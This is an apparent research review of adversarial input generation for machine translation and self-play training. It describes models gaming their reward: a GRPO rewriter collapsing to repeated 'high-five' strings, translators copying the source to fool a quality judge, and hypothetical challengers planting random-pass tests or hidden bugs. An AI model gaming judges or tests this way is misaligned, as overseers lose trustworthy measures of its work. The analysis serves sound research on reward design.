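Human raters scored the two-phase texts well below the originals, although the two sets have almost the same average perplexity (68.5 against 69.3) and are just as fluent by that measure. The average grammar score fell from 4.0, which the instructions define as minor imperfections, to 2.4, between major problems and noticeable issues. Plausibility, or how likely the text is to appear in real online content, fell from 4.4 to 2.8. Both differences are far larger than their margins of error. In the conference abstract, Kalikman and colleagues call the texts "reasonably natural", which is generous for a grammar score of 2.4. The sentence about Marta is much cleaner than the average result.

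Perplexity is a common stand-in for fluency, and it works reasonably well on texts that nobody has optimized for it. Phase 2, however, optimizes only for low perplexity. In 40 steps the search scores up to 128,000 candidates and selects the one with the lowest perplexity, so neither perplexity nor Sentinel's score is a fair test of the result. Kalikman and colleagues avoided this circularity when they measured difficulty, but not when they compared perplexity. They do conclude from the human ratings that perplexity misses some aspects of naturalness.

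A text can have low perplexity and poor grammar because perplexity is an average over tokens. In a 17-token text with a perplexity of 20, replacing one typical token with one that the model gives a 1 in 10,000 chance raises the perplexity only to 29, if the other probabilities stay the same. A search can then make up for the bad word by choosing more predictable words elsewhere, but a human reader will still stumble over it.

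However, the match between 68.5 and 69.3 is partly a coincidence. The base texts' average has a 95 percent margin of ±42.6. If that margin is based on all 200 seeds, the standard deviation is about 300, so a few seeds with very high perplexities must be raising the average, and a typical seed is well below 69. The Iraq sentence had a perplexity of 20, and its replacement has a perplexity of 70. Medians might therefore show that the two-phase texts are less fluent than the originals even by Qwen's measure.

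Comparing the two variants avoids most of this problem. ATO-Direct uses perplexity only to choose among texts it has already produced, and its average perplexity is far worse, at 224.9 with a margin of 95. Yet human raters gave its texts 2.9 for grammar, compared with 2.4 for the two-phase texts, so perplexity ranks the two variants in the wrong order for grammar. Their plausibility scores, 3.0 and 2.8, were too close to separate them. The rule that allows only whole words preserved grammar better than 40 steps of optimising for fluency, probably because the search can't get around a fixed rule and because changing one to three words leaves most of a good sentence intact.

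The raters often disagreed about the exact numbers. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.18 for grammar and 0.28 for plausibility. After adjusting for how strict each rater was and how much of the scale they used, both rose to 0.41. Agreement was still modest, so the half-point difference between the variants is less certain than the 1.6-point drop from the originals.

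### Are the translation errors real?

Kalikman and colleagues argue that many of the errors are the system's fault, because an unexpected combination of words can still be translatable. They support this with examples of NLLB leaving out words or whole sentences and adding things that weren't in the source.

The best example is a two-phase text that begins "His girlfriend outside of the video footage laughed as she took the video." The next sentence is about two employees breaking up a fight. NLLB's Spanish translation leaves out the sentence about the girlfriend, although NLLB had translated it correctly in the unmodified text. The omission is a genuine and serious failure, because the modified sentence is slightly odd but easy to understand, and any translator could have translated it. Kalikman and colleagues suspect that the unusual tokens caused the model's attention to skip that part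 of the text.

Another good example is ATO-Direct's sentence "A sorry investment at launch would be worth over $2 million today!", which NLLB translated into Spanish as an investment that initially seemed like a failure. "Sorry investment" is understandable English for a bad investment, but NLLB added the idea that it only seemed bad at first.

Other examples are weaker because the source text is partly to blame:

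- In "run interests of our athletes and clubs", NLLB left out "run". Kalikman and colleagues suggest that German could have used *Laufinteressen*, a compound meaning interests in running. But a human translator might also take "run" for a typing error and drop it.
- "It was my cable to assist you today" became a sentence about a telegram in Czech. A cable can be a telegram, and it is hard to see what a correct translation would be.
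- In a text about diabetes, methods "will not mince to people" who already have the disease. NLLB translated this as not being helpful, which may be close to what the original text meant.
- A pump has a "lifetime manufacturer joist", where the seed presumably had a word like "warranty". NLLB's Czech ignores the joist.

Someone who wants every word carried over, even a nonsensical one, will mark these omissions as mistakes, but a reader who wants a usable text may prefer them. The raters had to judge how well each translation conveyed the original meaning, which is difficult when the original has no clear meaning. Some of the drop from 3.8 to 3.4 may therefore come from the inputs.

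All these examples, and all the translations that people rated, come from NLLB, the weakest of the three systems. For Gemini and TranslateGemma, the only evidence that the texts cause real errors is automatic scores.

The study also has no human translations of the new texts, which would have shown how good a translation could be. Vilém Zouhar, one of its authors, later led a project that requires them. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) criticises automatically searched test sets as often unnatural and instead collects examples written by people. Each contributor must supply a correct translation and rules that check for the specific mistake the example should provoke. The platform accepts a submission only if the human translation passes every rule and most of the automatic translations fail at least one. A second person fluent in both languages then reviews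 whether the example is fair.

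## Training a language model to write difficult inputs

ATO has to run a new search for every text. Zogaj and colleagues instead trained a language model once to rewrite any English text so that it is harder to translate. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chatbot with 8 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

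The prompt is a request to make a text harder to translate while keeping it fluent, grammatical and close to the original meaning. The suggested methods are idioms, phrasal verbs, wordplay and nested clauses. Before training, the prompt alone had very little effect on translation scores. Llama's rewrites of the WMT25 texts were a third longer than the originals and had more complicated sentences, but CometKiwi, which the paper calls COMET, gave their translations an average score of 0.64, against 0.63 for the originals.

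### Learning from a group of rewrites

The training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for teaching a language model mathematics. Each training step has four parts:

1. The model writes several different rewrites of the same text.
2. The program gives each rewrite a reward, which is higher if the rewrite translates badly and also passes some checks on its quality.
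3. It converts each reward rᵢ into an advantage, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.
4. It adjusts the model's weights so that rewrites with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If four rewrites earn rewards of 1.2, 0.8, 0.4 and 0, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.45. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Older methods train a second network to predict the expected reward, whereas GRPO uses the group's mean. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that people often run GRPO with many samples per prompt because the advantage depends entirely on how a sample compares with the others.

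Because of the division by the standard deviation, rewards of 0.606, 0.602, 0.598 and 0.594 produce exactly the same advantages as the four rewards above. When a group's rewrites are about equally hard to translate, small errors by the judge can therefore determine which ones the training reinforces. A search for a single text exploits such an error once, but a trained model can learn to trigger it in every text it writes.

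GRPO limits how far the model can move in one update. It also subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually a copy saved before training. But in the formula that Zogaj and colleagues print, the reference is the model that wrote the current batch of rewrites, and training keeps replacing that model. This penalty slows the drift but doesn't keep the model close to where it started.

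### The five parts of the reward

The reward for a rewrite is a weighted sum:

r = 1.0 × r_difficulty + 0.4 × r_length + 0.8 × r_similarity + 0.5 × r_acceptability + 0.2 × r_errors

| Term | How the program computes it | What it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 5 × (score of the original − score of the rewrite), limited to between −2 and 2 | rewrites that are no harder than the original |
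| Length | highest when the number of words stays the same, −2 if it falls below half or rises above double | padding |
| Similarity | +0.5 if the rewrite's embedding has a cosine similarity of at least 0.70 with the original's, otherwise −0.5 | stock phrases and unrelated text |
| Acceptability | a classifier's probability that the text is acceptable English, rescaled to between −1 and 1 | word salad |
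| Errors | 1 − 2 log(1 + e) for e errors found by the grammar checker LanguageTool, but never below −2 | ungrammatical text |

The length term is there because judges tend to give long texts lower scores. *Penalizing Length* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on professional translations, increasing the length from one segment of a document to five. CometKiwi's score fell by 1.5 to 5.6 points out of 100, depending on the language, although the translations contained no errors. Without a length term, a rewriter could lower the score just by adding sentences.

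An earlier version of the similarity term kept rising as similarity approached 1. The model responded by making only tiny edits, and training collapsed sooner. An exact copy would have received no reward for difficulty, but the highest possible reward for both similarity and length. The final version gives the same similarity reward to everything above 0.70, so the model no longer benefits from staying closer than that.

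Zogaj and colleagues say that keeping the meaning is not a goal in itself, and the trained model does change it. One text mocks a celebrity's "valiant attempt to flog poshness to the little people". In the rewrite, this becomes "another swell shot at slumming it with the common folk", which is close to the opposite.

A large enough drop in the judge's score makes up for failing any of the checks. Falling below the similarity threshold lowers the model's reward by 0.8, which a further drop of 0.16 in CometKiwi's score offsets. A drop of 0.20 offsets going from certainly acceptable to certainly unacceptable English. The error term, with natural logarithms, reaches its lower limit at four errors, so a fifth doesn't lower the reward further.

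The weights don't show how much each term influences training, because GRPO only uses differences in reward within a group. If all the rewrites of a text pass the similarity threshold, they all get the same +0.5 and the term has no effect. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that the advantage follows the rewards that vary most within the group. Ichihara and colleagues trained small models to translate into Japanese with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Readability varied more, and one model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words until it stopped writing Japanese altogether. Its English output scored 0.99 for readability. Their remedy is to standardise each reward separately before adding them up, which the formula above does not do.

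### Four measures of difficulty

Zogaj and colleagues trained four models that differed only in the difficulty term. The first used Sentinel. The second and third used CometKiwi's scores for translations into Italian, one with translations by a small version of NLLB (600 million parameters) and the other with translations by a system from the University of Helsinki. The fourth used the average of those two scores. The table gives the results on WMT25. Lower scores mean harder texts.

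| Version | Sentinel | CometKiwi on NLLB | CometKiwi on Helsinki | CometKiwi average | RIX | Grammar errors per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts | −1.56 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Llama before training | −1.62 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 7.4 | 1.1 |
| Trained on Sentinel | −2.01 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 21.6 | 0.9 |
| Trained on NLLB | −1.97 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
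| Trained on Helsinki | −1.91 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| Trained on the average | −1.95 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

The model trained on Sentinel got the lowest Sentinel score, though only 0.06 below the model trained on the average of the other two measures. According to CometKiwi, its texts were slightly easier to translate than the originals, possibly because they contained fewer grammar mistakes.

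The readability index RIX, the number of long words per sentence, rose from 3.5 to 21.6. The average word grew by less than half a letter, so the sentences must have become several times longer. In one example, a series of short questions about the letters on old phone keypads became a single sentence joined by commas. Sentinel's score fell from −0.62 to −1.70, but CometKiwi's score for NLLB's translation rose from 0.58 to 0.68.

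*Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* helps explain this. Sentinel's scores have a correlation of −0.66 with text length, and Sentinel tends to rate strings of short, simple sentences as easy. The length term stopped the model from writing much longer texts, but the model could still join the existing sentences.

The paper's list of models includes sentinel-ref-mqm instead of the source-only sentinel-src-mqm. In *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, sentinel-ref-mqm is the reference-only version of Sentinel. If the list is correct, the program fed English source texts to a judge trained on human translations, and the experiment is a poor test of source-only difficulty estimation.

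Models trained on one translation system worked about equally well against the other. The model trained on NLLB lowered the Helsinki system's score to 0.50, the same as the model trained on the Helsinki system. The two systems may share weaknesses, but CometKiwi also judged both, and if it scores good translations of slang too low, slang will lower both scores. Averaging over two translation systems makes it less useful to exploit the quirks of one system, but only averaging over different judges could make it less useful to exploit the quirks of one judge.

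The best result, 0.48, comes from the judge that supplied the reward, and such a score can be misleading. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained translation models with a quality estimator as the reward, and for some languages the models learned to copy the source text instead of translating it. A quality estimator can give such a copy a perfect score. The rewriter could likewise have learned to lower CometKiwi's score without making the translations worse. Its texts also score lower than the originals on Sentinel, but Sentinel was trained on much the same human ratings as CometKiwi, so independent evidence has to come from human judgments.

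The effect carries over to texts the model never saw in training. On WMT24, the average CometKiwi score fell from 0.74 to 0.54, and on the five earlier test sets it fell from 0.82–0.85 to 0.61–0.63. The model therefore didn't just memorise changes to particular WMT25 texts, but all these scores come from the same judge.

### From idioms to "high-five"

Zogaj and colleagues show how the model rewrites one text at different stages of training. The original reads "This will be the year that Guinness loses its cool. Cheers to that!" After 1,500 steps, the model writes that the Guinness mystique is going flat and adds "Bottoms up". At step 2,000, it writes "This'll be the year Guinness gets its mojo whacked. Raise a glass to that!" At step 2,500, the rewrite begins with "Bust a gut" and ends with "high-five to that!" By step 3,000, it is just the word "high-five" seven times, separated by dashes.

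When words are reduced to their dictionary forms, the most common pair of neighbouring words in the original texts is "go to", which occurs 29 times across the whole data set. In the model's texts at step 3,500, the most common pair is "high high", with 1,965 occurrences, followed by "high stake" with 242. The model had come to rely on a few constructions that consistently earned reward.

The seven high-fives could win under the reward formula because they lowered the average of the two CometKiwi scores from 0.57 to 0.265, which adds 1.53 points for difficulty. The mojo version lowered it only to 0.495, which adds 0.38. If only the mojo version passed the similarity check, the high-fives' lead shrinks by 0.8 to 0.35, before the length and grammar terms. The length term wouldn't have been much of an obstacle, because seven words are just over half of the original 13, and a program that splits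 the text at spaces also counts the six dashes, for a total of exactly 13. Sentinel, which was not part of this reward, scored the high-fives −0.17 and the mojo version −0.95, so by its measure the high-fives were much easier to translate.

Reinforcement learning often collapses in this way. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, examine the usual objective, which maximises reward minus β times the distance from a fixed reference model. The best possible solution gives each text y the probability

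π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

where π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference model. Suppose two texts are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1. With β at 0.001, a common setting, the better one ends up e¹⁰⁰ times as likely, a factor of more than 10⁴³. A perfectly trained model would therefore still collapse.

A model can start to collapse onto one phrase even when another earns the same reward. The more common phrase turns up in more samples, so training reinforces it more often, which makes it more common still. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for a simplified learner that chooses from a fixed list of outcomes, and argue that the usual remedies only delay the collapse. They propose dividing each reward by how often the outcome occurs in its group of samples.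 A rewriting model probably also collapses because the same weights produce all its rewrites, so a phrase that lowers the score of any text is more useful than an idiom that fits only one.

### When to stop training

None of the five reward terms compares rewrites of different texts, so the model can repeat a phrase in every rewrite without losing reward. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out more generally that scores for individual outputs don't reveal a collapse, because each output may score well. Zogaj and colleagues therefore tracked three measures of variety across the whole set: the most common word pairs, the number of different topics, and Self-chrF, which measures how many character sequences pairs of texts share. They also monitored grammar errors, length and naturalness, which Llama itself rated.

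They chose the model from step 2,000. Earlier versions wrote good English but hadn't lowered the translation scores enough. After step 2,000, the scores mostly kept falling, but naturalness dropped steeply, the number of topics shrank, Self-chrF rose sharply and the texts became unrealistically long. *PragReST* (2026), a study of training models to understand implied meanings, instead kept the version with the highest reward on new examples. Under that rule, they would probably have chosen a collapsed version of the rewriter.

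Step 2,000 may already have been a little late. The most common word pair was still "go to", with 30 occurrences, followed by "low key" with 28, and "real deal" and "dead set" with 27 each. These counts look much like those of ordinary text, but none of the last three pairs is among the five most common in the originals.

The checkpoint was also chosen using WMT25, the same texts that the model had trained on. The number of topics fell only from 403 to 400 on WMT25, but by between 6 and 15 percent on the six other test sets. Llama's naturalness rating rose from 82 to 87 on WMT25 but fell on every other set, by as much as 11 points on WMT21. With a separate set of texts for choosing the checkpoint, training might have stopped earlier.

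The Sentinel results come from step 3,500. By then the model trained on the average had collapsed, but the Sentinel-trained model still covered 430 topics, so how soon a model collapses evidently depends on the judge.

### What human raters found

Ten native German speakers with advanced English rated 50 of the WMT25 texts. Each text appeared in three versions, in random order: the original, a rewrite by Llama before training, and a rewrite by the model trained on the average. A German translation by NLLB appeared next to each version. Each rater scored all three versions of 30 texts on a scale from 1 to 100, so each version received about six ratings. The training had used only Italian translations, so using German also tested whether the difficulty carries over to another language.

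| Version | Grammaticality | Naturalness | Translation quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.8 | 67.1 | 56.5 |
| Llama before training | 74.8 | 64.4 | 57.6 |
| Trained model | 67.1 | 60.0 | 41.3 |

The 15.2-point drop in translation quality is very unlikely to be chance. With 50 texts, its 95 percent interval would include zero only if the change varied between texts with a standard deviation of more than 50 points, which is hard to imagine on a 100-point scale. A standard deviation of about 25 would be enough for the interval to include zero for the 7.1-point drop in naturalness. For the 2.6-point drop in grammaticality, about 9 would be enough, so that drop may well be chance.

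The strongest evidence that the method works is that people also found the translations of the rewrites worse. CometKiwi may still misjudge some of them, but its errors can't fully explain the lower scores. It is unclear how far this result applies to better translation systems, because the small NLLB model already translated the originals poorly, scoring only 56.5, and the experiments included no translation system based on a current large language model.

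The raters also found both sets of WMT25 rewrites less natural than the originals. Llama had rated both sets as more natural, giving 92 to the rewrites it wrote without training and 87 to the trained model's. Llama's naturalness score, one of the signals for choosing the checkpoint, therefore changed in the wrong direction, perhaps because Llama was rating text in its own style.

### Does poor fluency explain the drop?

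Zogaj and colleagues argue that less fluent English does not by itself explain why the rewrites translate badly. Translation quality fell by much more than naturalness or grammaticality did. Also, among the 50 rewrites, less fluent texts did not clearly have worse translations. Translation quality had a rank correlation of only 0.17 with grammaticality and 0.20 with naturalness, neither statistically significant. For the originals and the untrained model's rewrites, the correlations with grammaticality were 0.48 and 0.59.

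Fifty points are too few to support the second argument. The 95 percent intervals run from about −0.12 to 0.43 for the correlation of 0.17 and from about −0.09 to 0.46 for the correlation of 0.20, so a moderate relationship is quite possible. If the true correlation were 0.3, the result from a sample of this size would fall short of significance more than 40 percent of the time. The difference from the originals is also uncertain, since the gap between 0.48 and 0.17 has a p-value of about 0.09 when the two groups are treated as independent. The difference from the untrained rewrites is clearer, with a p-value of about 0.01.

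The main problem is that the correlation compares rewrites with each other, while the question is why rewrites differ from originals. More data wouldn't fix this. Suppose the training made every text equally odd, and the oddness made every translation 15 points worse. Lost fluency would then be the entire cause, but fluency wouldn't correlate with translation quality among the rewrites because it wouldn't vary. A better test would compare each rewrite with its original and check whether the rewrites that lost the most fluency also lost the most translation quality.

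The argument from the size of the drops is stronger, although a point of naturalness may not equal a point of translation quality. If both ratings are equally spread out, a correlation of 0.5 means that a one-point drop in naturalness goes with a half-point drop in translation quality, on average. The 7.1-point drop in naturalness would account for about 3.6 points of the 15.2-point drop in translation quality. Noise in the ratings weakens the measured correlation, so the true effect is probably larger, but it would have to be about four times as large to explain the whole drop. Fluency probably contributes something but is unlikely to be the main cause.

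Neither rating measures whether a text has a clear meaning. "Guinness gets its mojo whacked" is grammatical, and someone might well write it in a jokey column. But a translator would have to guess whether the beer is losing its popularity, its image or its taste, and a rater could mark down any of those guesses.

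## Inputs that nobody could handle well

A low score on a defective input is correct, but the system is not at fault. Distinguishing such a case from a system failure requires estimating Q*(x), the quality of the best possible output for input x.

Nobody can measure Q*(x) directly, but the quality of any competent translator's attempt is a lower limit for it. Suppose the system's translation deserves 60 out of 100. If a professional's translation of the same text deserves 95, the text can be translated well and the system has failed. If the professional's also deserves 60, the text may be impossible to translate well, although a better translator might still manage it.

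MT-breaker's flying lesson is a genuine failure by this test. In the Czech run that Zouhar and colleagues print, the system translated "unusual attitudes" correctly but turned "spins" into *výkruty*, which are rolls. A competent translator would have used *vývrtka*, Czech pilots' ordinary word for a spin.

### Hard texts with and without a seed

Zouhar and colleagues tested MT-breaker on 100 English seed texts from WMT24. They prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro to edit each text so that it would be exceptionally hard for a machine to translate. Google Translate, Gemma 3 and two versions of Gemini translated the texts into Czech, German, Chinese, Vietnamese and Polish. Two judges, MetricX-24 and a prompted Gemini model, scored the translations from 0 to 100. The researchers allowed only grammatical edits, partly because the judges had been trained on mostly grammatical texts.

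Besides this seeded search, the researchers ran a seedless one, in which the editor wrote the first text itself and then revised it. As a baseline, the language model also wrote texts in a single attempt, without seeing any translation. One version of this baseline generated ten such texts and kept the lowest-scoring one, which gave it as many chances as a ten-round search.

The table shows the averages over all systems and languages. A language model rated naturalness, grammaticality and word rarity, also from 0 to 100.

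| Texts | Gemini judge | MetricX | Naturalness | Grammaticality | Word rarity | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT seeds | 89.8 | 87.3 | 92.9 | 92.3 | 17.7 | 247 |
| Single attempt | 81.9 | 76.1 | 57.5 | 96.2 | 46.2 | 126 |
| Worst of ten attempts | 73.9 | 72.9 | 54.2 | 95.7 | 46.1 | 131 |
| MT-breaker, seeded | 67.5 | 76.8 | 82.7 | 87.7 | 35.7 | 262 |
| MT-breaker, seedless | 45.4 | 57.9 | 29.8 | 94.2 | 54.8 | 148 |

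The seedless texts have by far the lowest scores and are the least natural. They are full of rare words and convoluted sentences, but a grammar check would not filter them out because their grammar is slightly better than that of the seeds. The seeded texts are much closer to ordinary writing. The Gemini judge rates them as harder than the worst of ten single attempts, but MetricX rates them as easier.

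Some of the single attempts are grammatical but can't be translated well. One begins "The grizzled grackle, having grabbled a grub, gargled a guttural garble". A translator can hardly keep both the meaning and the alliteration, and a rater can mark down the loss of either. Zouhar and colleagues suspect that the language model imitates what people online call hard to translate, which mostly means hard for human translators.

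### How much comes from picking the lowest score

Keeping the worst of ten single attempts lowers the Gemini judge's score from 81.9 to 73.9 and the MetricX score from 76.1 to 72.9. All the texts come from the same prompt, so selection explains the difference. Texts from the seedless search score another 28.6 points lower on the Gemini judge, which suggests that repeated editing accounts for most of the search's effect.

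However, the control probably understates the effect of selection in MT-breaker, because picking the lowest of ten scores has more effect when the scores differ more, and the single attempts were repetitive. "It is what it is." appears several times among the few selected examples the paper prints.

Another variant of the search, in which the editor also saw the judge's score after every round, gives a better idea of how much selection lowers the score. Seeing the scores made the seedless texts easier. Their final score, averaged over the two judges, was 62.7, compared with 51.6 when the editor didn't see the scores. The average score in each round was the same either way, so the 11-point difference must come from picking the lowest-scoring version. That difference is about twice the 5.6 points that selection contributed in the control. Zouhar and colleagues explain that an editor that sees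 the scores keeps reworking the lowest-scoring text, which can be a dead end, so its ten versions vary less.

### What professional translators did with the same texts

Zouhar and colleagues then hired professional translators to produce Czech and German versions of the texts the search had found for Gemini 2.5. Professional raters marked errors in both Gemini's and the human translations, following MQM, and gave each translation an overall score, as in ESA.

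Averaged over both languages, the Gemini judge's score for the system fell from 91.8 on the seeds to 46.9 on the seedless texts, while the raters' MQM score fell from 93.8 to 81.1. The two scores use different scales, so these figures don't show that the judge exaggerated the decline by a factor of three or four. The Gemini judge works from a prompt in which 60 means fair and 40 means poor. The researchers calculated the MQM score by multiplying the penalty points by 4 and subtracting the result from 100. The drop of 12.7 therefore means 3.2 more penalty points per text, which is less than one extra major error. If they had multiplied by 10, the same ratings would have shown a drop of 32.

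The two averages also weight the languages differently. The 46.9 pools all the texts that the professionals translated, about two thirds of which are Czech, while the 81.1 is close to the midpoint between the languages. The results for each language are more informative:

| | Czech, seeds | Czech, seedless | German, seeds | German, seedless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini judge, system | 91.8 | 56.6 | 91.7 | 27.1 |
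| Gemini judge, professionals | 85.8 | 66.1 | 88.6 | 45.6 |
| MQM, system | 90.0 | 72.4 | 97.6 | 89.8 |
| MQM, professionals | 89.8 | 91.0 | 95.8 | 87.5 |
| ESA, system | 56.8 | 51.9 | 79.2 | 57.1 |
| ESA, professionals | 58.9 | 56.3 | 79.8 | 53.5 |
| Texts the professionals left untranslated | 0% | 4% | 1% | 53% |

The Czech search found genuine failures by the system, judging by the MQM scores. The system lost 17.6 points on the seedless texts while the professionals lost none, so better translations were possible. In German, the system and the professionals both lost about 8 points, which suggests that the texts themselves were hard to translate well.

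The overall scores for the same translations, however, hardly changed in Czech for either translator, while in German they fell by more than 20 points for both. Zouhar and colleagues conclude that machine and human translations differ very little, so the inputs are difficult for people too. This conclusion fits the overall scores but not the Czech error marks. Perhaps the Czech raters were so strict, giving even the seeds overall scores below 60, that their scores had little room to fall for additional errors.

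The professionals left more than half of the German seedless texts untranslated. The table's other rows exclude those texts, so the professionals' averages cover only the rest. But a refusal doesn't prove that a text is untranslatable. Gemini's translations of the refused German texts got an average MQM score of 85.2, not far below the 89.8 for the others, and the two groups' overall scores were almost the same. The Gemini judge gave the refused group 60.7, more than twice its score for the texts the professionals translated. The search ran separately for each language, so the large difference between the German and Czech refusal rates could come from the texts or from the translators' habits.

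Starting the search from a real text avoids most refusals, but the resulting texts are still harder for both the system and the professionals to translate. The professionals left only 1.5 percent of the seeded texts untranslated. Compared with the seeds, the average MQM score fell by 7.0 points for the system and by 4.6 for the professionals, about two thirds as much.

### When a challenger earns reward for the solver's failures

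Self-play training makes the search for low scores a game between a challenger, which writes tasks, and a solver, which attempts them. Both learn from the result. If the challenger is rewarded only for the solver's failures, it gets the highest reward by writing impossible tasks.

In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) had one small Llama model play both a challenger, which wrote questions, and a solver, which answered them. The solver tried to get high scores from a reward model, and the challenger's reward was the negative of the solver's average score. They penalized drift from the original model to discourage the challenger from writing meaningless strings, but some of the games still degenerated into what they call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the solver also found a shortcut by answering most questions in Python, whether or not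 that helped.

After 500 rounds of training, the challenger asked a sensible question about Montessori schools. After 1,000, it asked for a working submarine that could dive to 100 metres using the air from one scuba tank. The request began "Follow these steps" but contained no steps, and no chatbot could produce a tested submarine. Some answers would still be better than others. The solver wrote that the pressure at that depth is about 1,000 times the pressure at sea level, when it is about 11 times. A defective input can therefore expose a real mistake, but the low score doesn't show how many of the lost points were due to that mistake.

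To keep the game sensible, Kuba and colleagues added a second score, given by a frozen copy of the original model, to both players' rewards. Two of the score's seven points depend on the instruction, one for an identifiable task and one for clear, specific wording, and the other five depend on the answer. They found that training could then continue more or less indefinitely.

The measured benefit of the extra score was modest. GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with the original model's on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions. Because ties are possible, the original model would win only about a third of the comparisons against itself. When training started from the original model, the win rate was 40.6 percent with the extra score and 40.1 without it, a difference of about four instructions. When training started from a model that had already had conventional reinforcement learning, the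 win rate rose from 40.9 to 43.1 percent with the extra score and fell to 40.0 without it. These figures measure the solver's general ability, so they don't show whether the challenger wrote fewer impossible tasks.

Running code allows a stricter check. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, trained one model both to insert bugs into real software and to repair them. A program confirms that the tests pass on the original code, that some fail once the bug is in place, and that every changed file contributes to the bug. The solver then makes several attempts, typically eight. If s is the share that succeed, the challenger's reward is

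- −1 if the bug fails the checks,
- −0.8 if s is 0 or 1,
- 1 − 1.8s otherwise.

A bug that the solver fixes once in eight attempts gets a reward of 0.775, but one that it never fixes gets −0.8. With eight attempts, the expected reward is highest when the solver succeeds about a quarter of the time.

Wei and colleagues show that a challenger could exploit a rule that treats a bug as a fair task if the solver sometimes fixes it. The challenger could write a test that passes at random a quarter of the time, whatever the solver does. If the rules require repeatable results, the test can derive its random number from the text of the submitted code and make an exception for the original. If the challenger can't change the tests, it can hide the random failure in the software and scramble the rest until nobody can find it. Greater skill would then not improve the solver's success rate.

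Another strategy uses solvable tasks that teach only one thing. The challenger could keep lengthening a multiplication problem, or chain together tasks that the solver gets right 90 percent of the time. Chaining thirteen of these tasks lowers the success rate to about 25 percent without requiring any new skill.

These strategies are theoretical. In practice, Wei and colleagues found that a challenger given only a simple prompt made trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. Instructing it to remove large pieces of code or undo past changes gave better results. A challenger rewarded only for passing the checks trained the solver nearly as well as one also rewarded for difficulty, perhaps because a success rate based on a few attempts is too noisy to learn from. Wei and colleagues add that tasks that are too hard make training less efficient but do no harm. Such tasks do more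 damage in a search for weaknesses, because each one counts as a finding.

Open-ended tasks have no tests to run, so *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge. The challenger writes tasks based on Wikipedia articles, and the solver answers them by searching for information without seeing the original article. The judge writes marking criteria from the article and uses them to grade the answers. The challenger's reward is highest when the solver meets half of the criteria on average and zero when it meets all or none, so the challenger gets no reward for a completely impossible task.

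That allowed a different exploit, and the challenger began to write generic tasks that had nothing to do with the article but still got middling grades. The grading criteria came from the article, so presumably the solver couldn't guess them from such a task and met some only by luck. Kwan and colleagues therefore check that each task names things the solver can identify and relates to the article. After three rounds of training, Qwen3-8B averaged 43.1 on eight benchmarks with the checks and 37.4 without them, slightly below the untrained model's 37.7. The difference was small after two rounds, so a shorter trial might not have revealed the problem.

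*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) rewards the challenger for low scores but subtracts a penalty for near-duplicate tasks and rejects output in the wrong format. Neither rule checks whether a task has a good answer. A later step trains the solver on the tasks where its answers vary most in score, which should exclude those where every answer is equally bad. The solver improved over ten rounds, but the study didn't test any of these rules separately, so their effect is unknown. *WIST* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar filter, skipping a document if, for each question drawn from it, the solver is either always right or always wrong.

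In *J-Zero*, an outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, compared the solver's answers with the challenger's own answers to the same tasks. The solver's win rate fell from 87.9 to about 66 percent during training. Chu and colleagues attribute the drop to harder tasks on which both models struggle. It is still a small warning sign, because the win rate would also fall if more of the tasks had no good answer, and the win rate alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

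### Rewarding the gap to a better solver

A more direct remedy is to reward regret, which is the difference between the best achievable result and the system's result:

regret(x) = Q*(x) − Q(x, f(x))

This is the middle part of the earlier three-way split, so it leaves out what the input makes impossible. In practice, a second solver has to stand in for the best possible one. The example below uses invented scores and assumes the judge is accurate.

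| Input | System's score | Reference solver's score | Reward for a low score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word salad | 15 | 18 | 85 | 3 |
| Alliterative grackle | 45 | 55 | 55 | 10 |
| Flying lesson | 60 | 95 | 40 | 35 |
| Simple sentence | 96 | 97 | 4 | 1 |

A search for the lowest score would choose the word salad, and a search for the highest regret would choose the flying lesson.

The idea comes from training game-playing agents. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) explains that an adversary that designs levels to make an agent fail has an incentive to build impossible ones. Dennis and colleagues introduced PAIRED in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), which adds a second agent called the antagonist. The adversary's reward is the regret, measured as the antagonist's result minus that of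 the protagonist, the agent in training. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) notes that an unsolvable level has a regret of 0, so the adversary gains nothing from it. As the protagonist improves, the adversary has to find harder levels that the antagonist can still solve, and *PACE* (2026) describes this as a curriculum that adapts to the agent's ability.

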